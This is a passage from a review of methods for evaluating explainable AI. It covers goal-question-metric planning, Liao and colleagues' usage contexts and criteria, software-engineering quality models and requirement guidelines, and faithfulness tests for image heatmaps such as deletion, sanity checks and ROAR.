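The fourth step exposed a mistake in the hospital design. The first prototype listed the changes that would most reduce a patient's predicted risk. This technically answered the question of how to get a different prediction, but the list included past emergency visits, which no doctor can undo. The team noticed because one of the reasons they had recorded was that users wanted help choosing the next step for a patient. They excluded unchangeable features from the suggestions and linked many of the others to something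 a doctor could do, such as ordering a pneumonia vaccine.

The recorded reasons therefore revealed goals that the question categories did not. Participants who asked why a patient was at risk wanted to understand the patient, choose an intervention, decide how much time to spend, or judge whether to believe the prediction. The procedure finds these goals by starting with people's questions and asking why they want to know, which reverses the order of GQM. It also asks what a good answer would look like, and the responses can help a team write an interpretation rule. However, Liao and colleagues leave each team to decide when a design is good enough. They also withhold the final system and the last round of user research for proprietary reasons, so readers can see how the procedure improved a prototype but not whether doctors made better decisions with it.

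### Twelve criteria in six contexts

The next project concerned evaluation directly. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, argue that the importance of each quality of an explanation depends on what the user is trying to do. They distinguish six usage contexts:

- model improvement, such as finding the cause of a model's errors
- capability assessment, in which a new user finds out what the system can do and where it fails
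- decision support, in which a user decides whether to act on a prediction
- adapting control, in which a user adjusts how the system works with his or her data
- domain learning, in which a user wants to learn about the subject, such as investment
- model auditing, such as checking that the model complies with the law

From the literature they also compiled twelve criteria for a good explanation, with notes on how researchers measure each one or might do so.

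| Criterion | What the explanation should do | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Be true to how the AI reaches its recommendations | Existing computed scores |
| Completeness | Cover everything the AI uses, or apply to many recommendations | Coverage across groups in the data |
| Stability | Stay consistent for similar cases | Existing computed scores |
| Compactness | Give only necessary information | Count of units of information |
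| Uncertainty communication | Show how sure the AI is | No established method |
| Interactivity | Answer follow-up questions | Depends on the interactions on offer |
| Translucence | Be open about the explanation's own limits | Comparison with its true limits |
| Comprehensibility | Be easy to understand | Speed and correctness of understanding |
| Actionability | Help the user decide what to do next | Success at the user's goal |
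| Coherence | Fit what the user already knows | Users' ratings |
| Novelty | Tell the user something new | Users' ratings |
| Personalisation | Suit the user's needs and preferences | Users' ratings |

Participants in two surveys rated the importance of each criterion in each context on a five-point scale. The first survey had 35 participants, all XAI experts and nearly all researchers. Each expert considered one of five applications: investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending. The experts' ratings of the criteria varied with the context. The paper reports an F value and a p value for this result that do not match, but the result is significant on either. The ratings did not differ detectably between applications, but with about seven experts per application, the survey could easily have missed a difference.

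For the second survey, the researchers used Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to recruit people who owned financial assets. These end users considered only the investment application, and they skipped model improvement because most had no experience of it. They first learned the twelve criteria through exercises about film recommendations and had to get at least half of the exercises right. Of the 37 who finished, the researchers excluded five who had taken less than ten minutes, which left 32.

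The table shows the leading criteria for both groups combined, along with those rated noticeably higher or lower than in other contexts. Only experts rated model improvement.

| Context | Leading criteria | Higher than elsewhere | Lower than elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model improvement | Faithfulness, stability | Stability | Interactivity |
| Capability assessment | Comprehensibility, uncertainty, translucence, faithfulness, stability, personalisation | Comprehensibility, uncertainty, personalisation | Faithfulness, interactivity, completeness |
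| Decision support | Uncertainty, translucence, faithfulness, comprehensibility, interactivity, actionability | Uncertainty, comprehensibility, actionability | Stability, completeness |
| Adapting control | Translucence, uncertainty, faithfulness, interactivity, stability | Interactivity (experts), personalisation (end users) | Comprehensibility |
| Domain learning | Stability, faithfulness, comprehensibility, translucence, completeness, uncertainty, interactivity | Stability, comprehensibility, completeness | Uncertainty |
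| Model auditing | Faithfulness | Completeness | Comprehensibility |

Faithfulness ranked first overall, which supports researchers' practice of measuring it. Translucence and uncertainty communication ranked close behind, although few XAI techniques provide either. Novelty, compactness and coherence ranked near the bottom.

Liao and colleagues conclude that users will give up some faithfulness in certain contexts, such as capability assessment. The ratings support this only weakly. Faithfulness averaged 4.10 out of 5 for capability assessment and 4.66 for auditing, so participants considered it important in both. Participants also never had to choose between a faithful explanation and one that was easy to understand.

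Experts and end users disagreed most clearly about personalisation. For adapting control, experts gave it an average of 2.94 and end users 4.09. Experts cared more about interactivity. For decision support, it was their highest-rated criterion at 4.29, while end users gave it 3.81. For capability assessment, experts gave compactness 4.00 and end users 3.12. Liao and colleagues suggest that experts imagine a user who questions the system, whereas end users would like the system to offer a suitable explanation without being asked. They add that the two groups may have understood the terms differently. The groups differed in how much they valued certain criteria overall, but not detectably in how their priorities shifted between contexts.

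### Contexts and criteria as goals and questions

A usage context fills two slots of the GQM goal template, the purpose and the context, and the leading criteria are candidates for the quality focus. The survey defined many criteria from the user's side, so it takes little rewording to turn them into questions. For the loan officer, the relevant context is decision support, where uncertainty communication rated highest. A team could continue from there as follows:

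- **Goal:** evaluate the feature attributions with respect to how well they convey uncertainty, from the viewpoint of the loan officer, in the daily processing of applications.
- **Question:** can the officer tell from the explanation when the model is unsure?
- **Metric:** the share of applications for which the officer's judgement of the model's certainty matches its actual certainty.

The metric follows a suggestion by Liao and colleagues, who point out that the popular simplified task of predicting the model's output would not measure this quality. The ranking helps the team avoid a test that is easy to run but has little to do with the officer's decision. The team still has to write the interpretation rule, since the survey doesn't indicate how often officers must be right.

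The viewpoint slot is harder to fill. Liao and colleagues define contexts by objective because people in any role may share an objective, such as checking a model for bias. That is a sensible reason not to infer people's needs from their job titles. But experts and end users rated the same criteria differently, which suggests that who is asking also matters.

Ranking criteria also does not produce metrics, as the authors acknowledge. They separate what to evaluate from how to measure it, describe their work as only a start on measurement, and warn that people's opinions may not match their behaviour. They defend the survey as a way to explore a large problem before anyone runs experiments on parts of it. This seems reasonable, given that six contexts and twelve criteria make 72 combinations.

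They are more ambitious when they suggest that a team could score a technique on every criterion, derive weights from the importance ratings, and add up the weighted scores for each context. They expect explanations by example to do well for decision support and badly for auditing, because such explanations are easy to understand and reveal uncertainty but are less stable and complete. Suppose one technique scores 0.8 on comprehensibility and uncertainty communication and 0.4 on stability and completeness. With the two groups' combined average ratings as weights for these four criteria, its weighted average is

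decision support: (4.07 × 0.8 + 4.31 × 0.8 + 3.88 × 0.4 + 3.34 × 0.4) ÷ 15.60 = 0.61

model auditing: (3.60 × 0.8 + 4.06 × 0.8 + 3.97 × 0.4 + 4.28 × 0.4) ÷ 15.91 = 0.59

The scores barely differ because all eight ratings lie between 3.3 and 4.4. To make the scores differ more between contexts, a team would have to widen the gaps between the weights, and it could not determine from the survey how much to widen them. A weighted sum also has the same flaw as the manager's average in the loan example, because high comprehensibility can make up for low faithfulness. It would be safer to use the ratings only to choose which criteria to measure.

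### Who speaks for the stakeholder

The practitioners interviewed in 2020 were speaking for users, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the results reflect only designers' views. They invited others to collect questions from end users, and the 2021 procedure includes this step. It also lets teams with little access to users pick the questions that seem to apply from the Question Bank. This is better than guessing without a list, but it means the team is again speaking for users.

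Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, checked the Question Bank against what people said while working. They watched 12 art historians use an image search system for their own research while thinking aloud, without prompting them to ask for explanations. Three researchers then matched the remarks to the 49 questions in their version of the list and had to add 11 new ones, such as what a button does, which museum a recommended painting comes from, and whether the system learns from the user's own actions. Participants frequently asked who was responsible for the system.

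Several of the new questions concern the interface. Sipos and colleagues report that the original authors had considered usability guidelines relevant to explainability but left such needs out because the guidelines did not show how to act on them. Sipos and colleagues object that a need exists whether or not anyone knows how to meet it. The same objection applies to Basili and Weiss's advice to discard goals that lack an adequate measure. A team may have to leave such a question unanswered but should keep it on the list so that readers can see the gap.

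Sipos and colleagues also had trouble telling the existing questions apart. They often matched the same remark both to a question about how the system makes predictions and to one about its overall logic. If a team sets priorities by counting questions, such overlaps can change the order. To address this, Sipos and colleagues wrote a definition for each question, but they had not yet tested the definitions on anyone outside their team. Even in this study, researchers decided which question a remark expressed.

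People who are asked directly for their questions may not know what to ask. In the hospital project, participants gave between three and twelve questions each, and the one who gave twelve had extensive experience with AI systems. Liao and colleagues recommend giving people a scenario or rough prototype to react to, splitting a complex system into steps, or showing them the Question Bank as a checklist. A checklist will probably produce more questions, but mostly ones that existing techniques can answer, so it makes sense to ask people for their own questions first, as the 2020 interviewers did with designers.

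The six contexts leave out some stakeholders. They describe people who use or inspect an AI system, and Liao and colleagues state that they excluded later objectives such as contesting a model's decision. In their survey's loan scenario, the system assists the loan officer. The refused applicant, who wants to know what she can change, has no obvious place in the table of contexts, so a team that took its goals from that table could easily overlook her.

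### Evidence from healthcare and reusable study designs

The surveys recorded opinions about imagined tasks. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) instead reviewed what researchers measure when real people evaluate explanations from working AI models. They searched five databases in May 2024, found 13,860 records and included 82 studies. In the last round of selection, they rejected 18 papers because the participants lacked relevant knowledge (for example, people without medical training judging predictions about breast cancer) and another 39 because the researchers had not evaluated the explanation itself.

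Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues complain that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance, and that existing frameworks group the properties of explanations without indicating when to measure each one. They split the user's experience into small, separately defined properties and offer guidelines for choosing among them based on the system and its users. Because they take users' characteristics into account, the guidelines restore something like the viewpoint that the 2022 contexts lack. One weakness is that the review treats how often researchers study a property as a sign that it is central. Researchers may study trust often because questionnaires about it are easy to find, so a hospital can't rely on a count of past studies to decide what to measure.

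A well-chosen property still needs a study that measures it, and a seminar the same year at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, addressed that problem. Dagstuhl's *Seminar 25142, Draft Schedule* (2025) lists an opening presentation of a taxonomy of explanation methods, evaluation criteria and usage scenarios, with mappings between them, followed by a discussion of missing or contentious concepts. The seminar report, *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), presents a refined taxonomy of criteria and practical guidance for experiments, with the aim of developing study designs that other researchers can reuse.

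A reusable design could supply the level that the ranked criteria lack. If it fixed the task, the type of participant and the measures for one criterion in one context, two teams could compare their results, and neither could pick a convenient test after seeing the data. But a new setting can change what a task measures. Doctors may correctly judge a diagnostic model's certainty mostly from their knowledge of the disease, with little help from the explanation. A lender that reused the design would need a group of loan officers who see no explanation, to find out how well they can judge the model's certainty without one.

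## Quality models for explainability in software engineering

Quality models are broader than a reusable study design, which covers one kind of experiment. A quality model is a structured list of the qualities a system can have, with ways to specify and evaluate them, and software engineers can reuse it across projects. They treat explainability as a non-functional requirement, one that concerns how well a system works, as security and speed do. Groen, Deters and colleagues write in *Requirements for cross-cutting qualities* that ISO 25010, a standard for software quality, poorly covers or omits qualities that cut across a whole system, including explainability.

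Hannah Deters, Jakob Droste and Kurt Schneider, software engineers at Leibniz University Hannover, have worked on this gap with several colleagues. They study explanations of software in general, which include explanations of how to operate it, what it does with personal data, and AI outputs.

### Explainability as a means to other goals

Deters, Droste and Schneider (2023) argue in *A Means to what End?* that explainability is a means to an end. A team adds explanations to a system to achieve another goal, such as transparency or user satisfaction, so evaluators need to know that goal before they can judge the explanations.

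The same explanation can help one user and harm another. Groen and colleagues describe a sceptical user, who needs a detailed account of how a system reached its response before she will trust it, and a carefree user, who needs to know the system's limitations so that he does not trust it blindly. An increase in trust is therefore good for the sceptical user but may be bad for the carefree one.

Explanations also have drawbacks. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt et al., 2025) cites findings that explanations can cause stress, add to users' mental load, and reduce trust by revealing flaws in a system that had seemed flawless. They can also make software slower, less secure and more expensive to develop. A team that measured only the explanations could therefore report an improvement while the system as a whole got worse.

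Deters and colleagues evaluate explanations against their goals by combining expert evaluation with what they call goal-oriented heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for good design. In an expert evaluation, a specialist inspects the product against a list of heuristics and notes where it breaks them, so the team doesn't have to recruit users. Deters and colleagues group the heuristics by the goals that explanations should achieve. The team chooses a goal, and the expert works through the heuristics for it. The expert can also inspect two versions of an explanation and compare their problems.

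Two invented heuristics for the loan officer's screen show why the grouping matters. The transparency heuristic requires the explanation to mention every feature that can change the recommendation, and the satisfaction heuristic requires that the officer can read the explanation in a few seconds. A list of the three largest attributions fails the first but meets the second. An expert working from one undivided list of heuristics would report a mixed result, but an expert who knew the goal could tell the bank whether the screen needs to change.

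Deters and colleagues tested the approach in an interactive user study with a high-fidelity prototype, a mock-up that behaves much like finished software. They cautiously conclude that matching heuristics to goals can make the assessment effective. The approach is attractive mainly because it costs little and because a broken heuristic points to a specific fault, which a low score for trust or satisfaction does not. But the expert is judging on the users' behalf, so she can notice that a screen omits postcode but not whether officers overrule the model at the right times. It therefore makes sense to use the heuristics to remove obvious faults before a user study, not to replace the study.

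### Ten aspects and three kinds of measure

The group's later quality model is much larger. *Exploring the means to measure explainability* (2025), which Deters, Droste and Schneider wrote with Martin Obaidi, identifies ten fundamental aspects of explainability from a literature review and collects criteria and metrics for them. The measures include 35 user-centred metrics, 69 questions for questionnaires, and 22 heuristics. The metrics and questionnaires require a study with users, while experts apply the heuristics.

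Suppose that the bank's goal is to make the model's recommendations transparent to loan officers. One aspect of transparency might be whether an officer understands a refusal, and a criterion for that aspect might be that she can identify the main reason for the refusal. The aspect, the criterion and the examples in the table are invented, but the three kinds of measure come from the Hannover model.

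| Kind of measure | Source of the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User-centred metric | Officers doing a task | Share of refusals for which the officer correctly names the feature that counted most |
| Questionnaire | Officers' ratings | "I understand why the model recommended refusal", from 1 to 5 |
| Heuristic | An expert's inspection | The screen shows which feature counted most |

These measures can give conflicting results. The expert might find nothing wrong with the screen, and the officers might rate their understanding at 4.5 out of 5 on average, yet name the right feature in only half of the refusals. All three results belong under the same aspect of the model. If the bank had written down the question "Can the officer name the main reason for a refusal?", only the task would measure this directly. The rating measures how well officers feel they understand, and the inspection shows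 that the information is on the screen.

The group's supplement to an earlier version of the model, *Literature references for the Explainability Quality Model* (2024), lists the papers behind each aspect, criterion and metric. Readers can use it to trace a metric back to the researchers who proposed it, whereas in a GQM model they could trace the metric back to a question that a particular project needs to answer.

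Such a catalogue is still useful because the literature is hard to search without one. In a preliminary review of 160 publications, Speith found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating XAI systems. Some of the terms overlapped, and others were different names for the same thing. A team that has already written its questions can look for measures in the Hannover model instead of searching the individual papers.

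The paper presents a procedure for applying the model and evaluates it in a small user study with practitioners and researchers. Such a study can help show whether people can work with the model, but it cannot establish the construct validity of 35 metrics, since each would need its own test.

### A full GQM tree for transparency

Ofem, Isong and Lugayizi (2024), in *Defining Metrics for Evaluating Transparency in Software Engineering Process*, explicitly use GQM and build all three levels. They want to measure how transparent the products of software development are to the people who work with them, focusing on requirements specifications, the documents that set out what a program has to do. They do not study AI models, but transparency, much like explainability, cannot be measured directly.

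Their solution is to measure five factors that the literature associates with transparency. Each factor becomes a question:

- What is the degree of accessibility of a software artefact?
- What is the degree of usability of a software artefact?
- What is the degree of understandability of a software artefact?
- What is the degree of modifiability of a software artefact?
- What is the degree of reusability of a software artefact?

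The metrics are on the level below the questions. The four metrics for accessibility are the availability of the information and of the channel that carries it, the portability of the channel, the ease of finding information, and the completeness of the information. The metrics for usability include how long use takes, effectiveness, efficiency, and user satisfaction.

The tree is structured correctly, but its questions add very little. "What is the degree of accessibility?" only restates the quality factor as a question, and the same wording would fit any other factor. It does not help a team choose among metrics, because anything ever called a measure of accessibility would answer it. The questions also do not distinguish between viewpoints. The goal lists developers, requirements engineers and the researcher, but all of them get the same five questions, although a developer and a researcher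 probably want different things from a specification.

The original GQM example also has a question nearly this bare, "What is the current processing speed?", under a goal about timeliness. But the questions next to it, about whether people follow the documented process and whether the project manager is satisfied, could not have come from rephrasing the goal. In the transparency tree, some metrics are closer to questions people would ask than the listed questions are. For example, a developer might ask whether she can find the information she needs, which is roughly what "ease of finding information" measures.

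Ofem and colleagues could have asked more specific questions, because they had collected stakeholders' transparency requirements in earlier work. They call determining such requirements a crucial step, but the questions in their 2024 model are not based on them. Instead, the metrics measure how far each requirement has been met through the corresponding quality factor. Suppose stakeholders required that testers can find out who changed a specification and why. The team could turn this requirement into a question and measure the share of changes for which testers find both answers within five minutes. If the requirement counts only towards accessibility, a specification could score well because it is portable and available to everyone, even though testers cannot find out who changed it.

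Like Briand and colleagues, Ofem and colleagues check their objective metrics against formal mathematical properties, especially those of length and size. They acknowledge that this framework does not suit the nominal and ordinal scales that subjective measures usually use, and they omit the formal properties when describing some of those measures. They also accept that factors such as understandability and relevance may need subjective measures. The formal check is therefore least applicable to the human side of transparency, which matters most for explanations.

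Recording what stakeholders ask is difficult. People who are offered an explanation tend to accept it because they see no downside, a habit that the Hannover group calls the why-not mentality. Open questions avoid this but require people to imagine what they might have wanted, which introduces a hypothetical bias. The why-not mentality can affect responses to checklists such as the XAI Question Bank, while hypothetical bias can affect interviews about imagined systems.

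Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues looked for signs of confusion that a program could record during use. They asked 66 people what software they had recently used, when they had needed an explanation, and what they had done then. They compiled 17 indicators in users' behaviour, eight in system events, and 14 in emotions or physical reactions. For example, one wrong password may be a typing error, but several in a row suggest that the user needs an explanation. The indicators come from people's memories, so someone still has to test whether they predict a need for explanation. They would also be of limited use in the case of the refused applicant, who may see the bank's decision only once and leave few traces of her confusion.

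### Using only the goal template

Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) use much less of GQM in *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews*. They used the GQM goal template to state their aim, which was to find out whether a language model could read a complaint about an app, write a requirement for the developers, and then write an explanation for users. The table compares this goal with that of the transparency tree.

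| Slot | Transparency tree | Study of generated explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Software requirements specifications | The effectiveness of generated requirements and explanations |
| Purpose | Evaluate, predict, compare and improve | Understand how they compare with manually written ones |
| Quality focus | Transparency, in relation to communication, maintainability and productivity | Clarity, correctness, relevance, level of detail, style and tone |
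| Viewpoint | Developers, requirements engineers and the researcher | Requirements engineers and end users |
| Context | Products of software development | A controlled study with expert review and user feedback |

Obaidi and colleagues fill in the GQM template, which is only the first step of the method, but do not build the levels beneath it. They go straight to two ordinary research questions. The first is how requirements engineers perceive generated requirements compared with manual ones, and which they prefer. The second is how users perceive generated explanations, and what their preferences are.

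For the comparison, four requirements engineers from an industrial automation manufacturer wrote a requirement and an explanation for each of 58 reviews of the Spotify app, and ChatGPT 3.5 generated its own versions. Eight other engineers from the company then chose between the manual and generated requirements, and 14 end users chose between the explanations, without knowing which ones ChatGPT had written. The engineers generally preferred the manual requirements, particularly for relevance and correctness. The users' preferences were mixed. They often liked the clarity and style of the generated explanations, but correctness remained a problem.

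The template was useful here because it made the researchers name two viewpoints, and they gave each group the texts it was competent to judge. Their questions are about particular people and a particular choice, so a vote can answer them. In this respect they are better than the five questions in the transparency tree, even though the tree follows GQM much further.

The missing level matters for correctness, however. Correctness is one of six qualities in the goal, but no question covers whether the explanations are true. The end users did not need to know how Spotify works internally, so a vote for an explanation is weak evidence that it describes the app accurately. A separate question about accuracy would probably have required a different judge, such as a Spotify developer.

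ChatGPT 3.5 is also far behind current models, so the particular balance between human and machine writing is out of date. Asking users to judge facts they cannot check would be a problem with any model.

### Writing requirements that someone can verify

A year later, much of the same group turned to the wording of requirements. In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) argue that vague explainability requirements lead to inconsistent results that are hard to validate. A tester cannot check a requirement that only asks for the system to explain itself well. A verifiable requirement includes objective criteria or tests, so it already supplies part of what a metric and an interpretation rule provide in GQM.

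The group reviewed the literature and interviewed three developers to collect 24 properties of a good requirement. They removed three that overlapped with others or did not concern wording, then asked 20 practitioners to rate the rest and choose the five most important. The final guideline has ten properties.

| Property | What the writer should do |
|---|---|
| Unambiguity | Use precise terms that allow one interpretation |
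| Clarity | Write short, active sentences |
| Understandability | Use plain language and consistent terms |
| Verifiability | State measurable criteria, such as times, counts or percentages |
| Readability | Use simple wording |
| Structuredness | Follow a template |
| Singularity | Describe one aspect per requirement |
| Objectivity | Rely on checkable facts and avoid words like "good" |
| Terminological clarity | Define terms and expand abbreviations |
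| Completeness | State the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome |

Some of the ten criteria are hard to tell apart. For example, the guideline defines an unambiguous requirement as one that allows only one interpretation, and a clear requirement as one that leaves no room for interpretation. A team that added up scores for all ten would count some faults twice.

The guideline omits correctness, although practitioners often put it among their top five. Obaidi and colleagues explain that nobody can judge from the text alone whether a requirement matches what the stakeholder needs. This is a good reason to leave correctness out of a guide to wording, but it means that a well-written requirement may still be wrong for the stakeholder.

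The bank in the loan example could write two verifiable requirements. The first is that whenever the model recommends refusal, the system shows the loan officer the three features with the largest attributions within two seconds. The second is that officers who see the attributions decide at least as many of 100 past applications correctly as officers who do not. A tester could confirm the first in an afternoon, but the bank could have met it in full while its officers' decisions got worse. The second would have exposed this problem, but checking it takes an experiment. Because the guideline requires measurable criteria without requiring a statement of their purpose, a team in a hurry will tend to write requirements of the first kind.

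Obaidi and colleagues built the guideline into a tool based on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. The tool drafts a requirement, scores it from 1 to 4 on each property and suggests revisions. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell by 23.5 per cent, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. The main statistical test was only just significant (p = 0.049). Because everyone wrote by hand first, practice may also account for some of the gain.

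In a separate study, 18 software developers compared the two sets of requirements. Their judgments showed no significant difference in how well the requirements were formulated or how much they would help with implementation. The developers judged the tool's version more helpful for implementation 124 times and the manual version 107 times, with 93 ties.

These studies provide evidence about the tool but hardly any about the guideline, because the practitioners also used the guideline when they wrote by hand. To find out whether the ten properties improve requirements, the researchers would need a comparison group that writes requirements without using the properties, and an outcome beyond developers' opinions. Obaidi and colleagues mention implementation defects and testing effort as examples of objective quality that they did not measure.

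A companion guideline, *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026), covers the explanations themselves. It draws on research on comprehensibility and related subjects, and on interviews in which users evaluated example explanations and said what they wanted from a good one. The users grouped their wishes under headings such as tone, simplicity and readability. The criteria therefore include users' views, but an explanation can be clear and pleasant and still be false.

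The tool's weakest requirements show that a requirement can be well worded and still be vague or miss the user's problem. One called for explanations that make the interface of a mathematics app easier to understand, and suggested tooltips and clearer error messages. It did not specify which parts of the interface confused people or how to tell whether the explanations had worked. Another called for error-free quantities of juice in a shopping list. The user probably needed the developers to correct the quantities, and no explanation would have helped.

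## Faithfulness scores for image heatmaps

Much of the research on whether an explanation is true of the model concerns images. An image classifier assigns a probability to each possible label for a photograph. A heatmap, also called a saliency map, is a feature attribution that colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the result. If the classifier labels a photograph "robin", the heatmap might highlight the bird's red breast.

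Suppose a developer wants to evaluate the faithfulness of such heatmaps before releasing a classifier. Her question is whether a heatmap shows what the model used, and she cannot answer it by looking at the heatmap. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person who sees an odd heatmap cannot tell whether the model works oddly or the heatmap is wrong. Even a sensible-looking heatmap may hide a flawed model.

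Comparing the heatmap with what a person would point to also does little to help. In the pointing game, people draw a box around each object, and a heatmap scores a hit if its highest-rated pixel lies inside the box. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, built a case in which this test fails. They used a simple model that reads handwritten digits. The model is linear, so its weights show exactly how it works. They changed the weights to make the top left pixel contribute most to every answer. This raised the scores of all the digits equally, so accuracy stayed at 79.51 per cent. The heatmaps remained perfectly faithful, but their pointing game score fell from 100 per cent to 0.

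### The deletion test

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, wanted a metric that does not depend on human judgement. A classifier might recognise cows by the grass around them, and a heatmap that highlights the grass would then deserve a good score. Their deletion test builds on earlier methods of altering an image and watching the model's output. It has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap.
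2. Remove the top-ranked pixels by replacing them with a fill, such as plain grey.
3. Run the altered image through the model and record the probability of the original label.
4. Repeat until no pixels are left, plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

If hₖ is the probability after *k* of *n* equal steps, and straight lines join the points, the area is

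deletion score = (1 ÷ n) × the sum, for k from 1 to n, of (hₖ₋₁ + hₖ) ÷ 2

A low score is good because it means the probability fell sharply as soon as the highlighted pixels were removed. The insertion test instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in order of importance, so a high score is good.

Petsiuk and colleagues used both tests to compare their own heatmap method, also called RISE, with three others on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With one of the two networks, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, against 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME. The four methods ranked in the same order on both tests and with both networks. This is encouraging, but the comparison may have favoured RISE, because it produces heatmaps by dimming random parts of an image and recording the model's output, which is close to what the deletion test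 does.

### How the fill can reverse the result

The deletion test requires something to replace the deleted pixels. Suppose a photograph is divided into four patches: a robin's head, its plain red breast, a branch and some sky. The model gives "robin" a probability of 0.90. Heatmap A ranks the patches in the order listed, and heatmap B swaps the head and the breast.

| Patches removed | A, grey fill | B, grey fill | A, blur | B, blur |
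|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Deletion score | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.525 | 0.600 |

B has the lower score and wins with grey fill, but A wins with blur. The heatmaps, the model and the photograph are the same each time. Only the second row of probabilities differs between A and B, because blurring the head destroys the eye and beak, while blurring the breast leaves it red. Grey fill also removes the colour.

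Petsiuk and colleagues chose a grey fill for deletion because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image, since the classifier might mistake an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. These are sensible reasons for expecting a clear curve from each fill, but they leave open what it means for a patch to be missing from the model's input.

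The developer's question was therefore incomplete. She could ask whether the model relies on the fine detail in a patch or on its detail and colour together, and each question needs a different fill. If a GQM model contained only the question "does this heatmap show what the model used?", either score would count as an answer.

### Checks on the heatmap methods

The first well-known attempt to evaluate heatmaps more rigorously tested the methods without scoring them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a heatmap shows what a trained model uses, it should change when the model loses its training. In one check, they replaced the model's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained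 a new model until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels. They compared its heatmaps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each pixel, passed both checks. Grad-CAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer, also passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Randomizing the weights hardly changed their heatmaps, which looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a classifier.

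With two further methods, the bird was still visible in the heatmaps after several blocks of the network had been given random weights. But the positive and negative values had changed so much that the correlation with the original heatmap was about zero, which anyone judging by eye would have missed.

The sanity checks are used to reject methods whose heatmaps stay the same when the model changes. Passing them does not show that a method is good, since a heatmap may change with the model and still highlight the wrong pixels. Whether a method fails also depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a reply from 2021, used specially built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. It reports that guided backpropagation passed a modified check on such tasks and that its heatmaps highlighted the right object.

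### Removing pixels and training again

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) raises a different objection to deletion. The classifier was not trained on images with greyed-out pixels, so its output may drop sharply because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the missing pixels mattered. The paper's test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the top-ranked pixels with an average colour in every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls.

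The original network classified 76.68 per cent of intact ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 0.5 per cent once a random 90 per cent of the pixels had been removed. A network retrained on pictures with the same share of pixels missing still reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained enough information for a fairly good classifier, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy happened because the images were unlike those it was trained on.

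Hooker and colleagues applied the test to 18 ways of estimating importance on three image collections, with five training runs for each condition. The basic methods, including plain gradients and guided backpropagation, did no better than a random ranking. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy heatmaps, clearly beat it. Plain gradients had passed the sanity checks, so a heatmap can depend on the model and still be a poor guide to which pixels carry information.

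Retraining fixes one problem, but the new network, despite having the same design, isn't the model whose heatmaps the developer wants to check. Suppose a scan shows the same disease in both lungs and the original model uses only the left one. A faithful heatmap highlights the left lung. If the developer removes that lung from every scan and retrains, the new model will learn to use the right lung and be just as accurate, so the faithful heatmap will get a bad score.

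Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but reply that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels informed the original model. They add that testing at several levels of removal can reveal duplicated information through a sudden drop in accuracy. Both replies are reasonable, and they support using ROAR to compare heatmap methods across a whole collection of images. ROAR cannot judge an individual heatmap.

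*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) identifies a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and a related test, ROAD, and advises caution in using either as a benchmark. The paper cites uses of ROAR as recent as 2025, so the test has stayed popular despite the criticism.

### How reliable are the scores?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested the metrics themselves in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They could not test validity directly because nobody has the true heatmap for a neural network. Instead, they tested reliability, meaning whether a metric gives consistent results, reasoning that an unreliable metric cannot be valid.

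They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and scored four heatmap methods and an edge detector on 10,000 test images. One of their metrics was the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), a close relative of the deletion score:

AOPC = (1 ÷ (L + 1)) × the average over all images of the sum, for k from 1 to L, of f(x₀) − f(xₖ)

Here f(x₀) is the model's output for the intact image, f(xₖ) is its output after *k* removals, and L is the number of removals. A high AOPC is good if the evaluator removes the most important pixels first, and a low AOPC is good if she removes the least important first, because removing those should have little effect on the output. The other metric, which its inventors called faithfulness, changes one pixel at a time and correlates the change in output with the pixel's rating.

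The choice of fill affected the ranking in this real experiment, as it did with the robin. Gradient × input came first when the fill was the average colour, while SHAP, another widely used attribution method, came first when the fill was random colours. Replacing the least important pixels first roughly reversed the ranking and put the edge detector among the best, even though it doesn't use the model and so cannot show what the model used.

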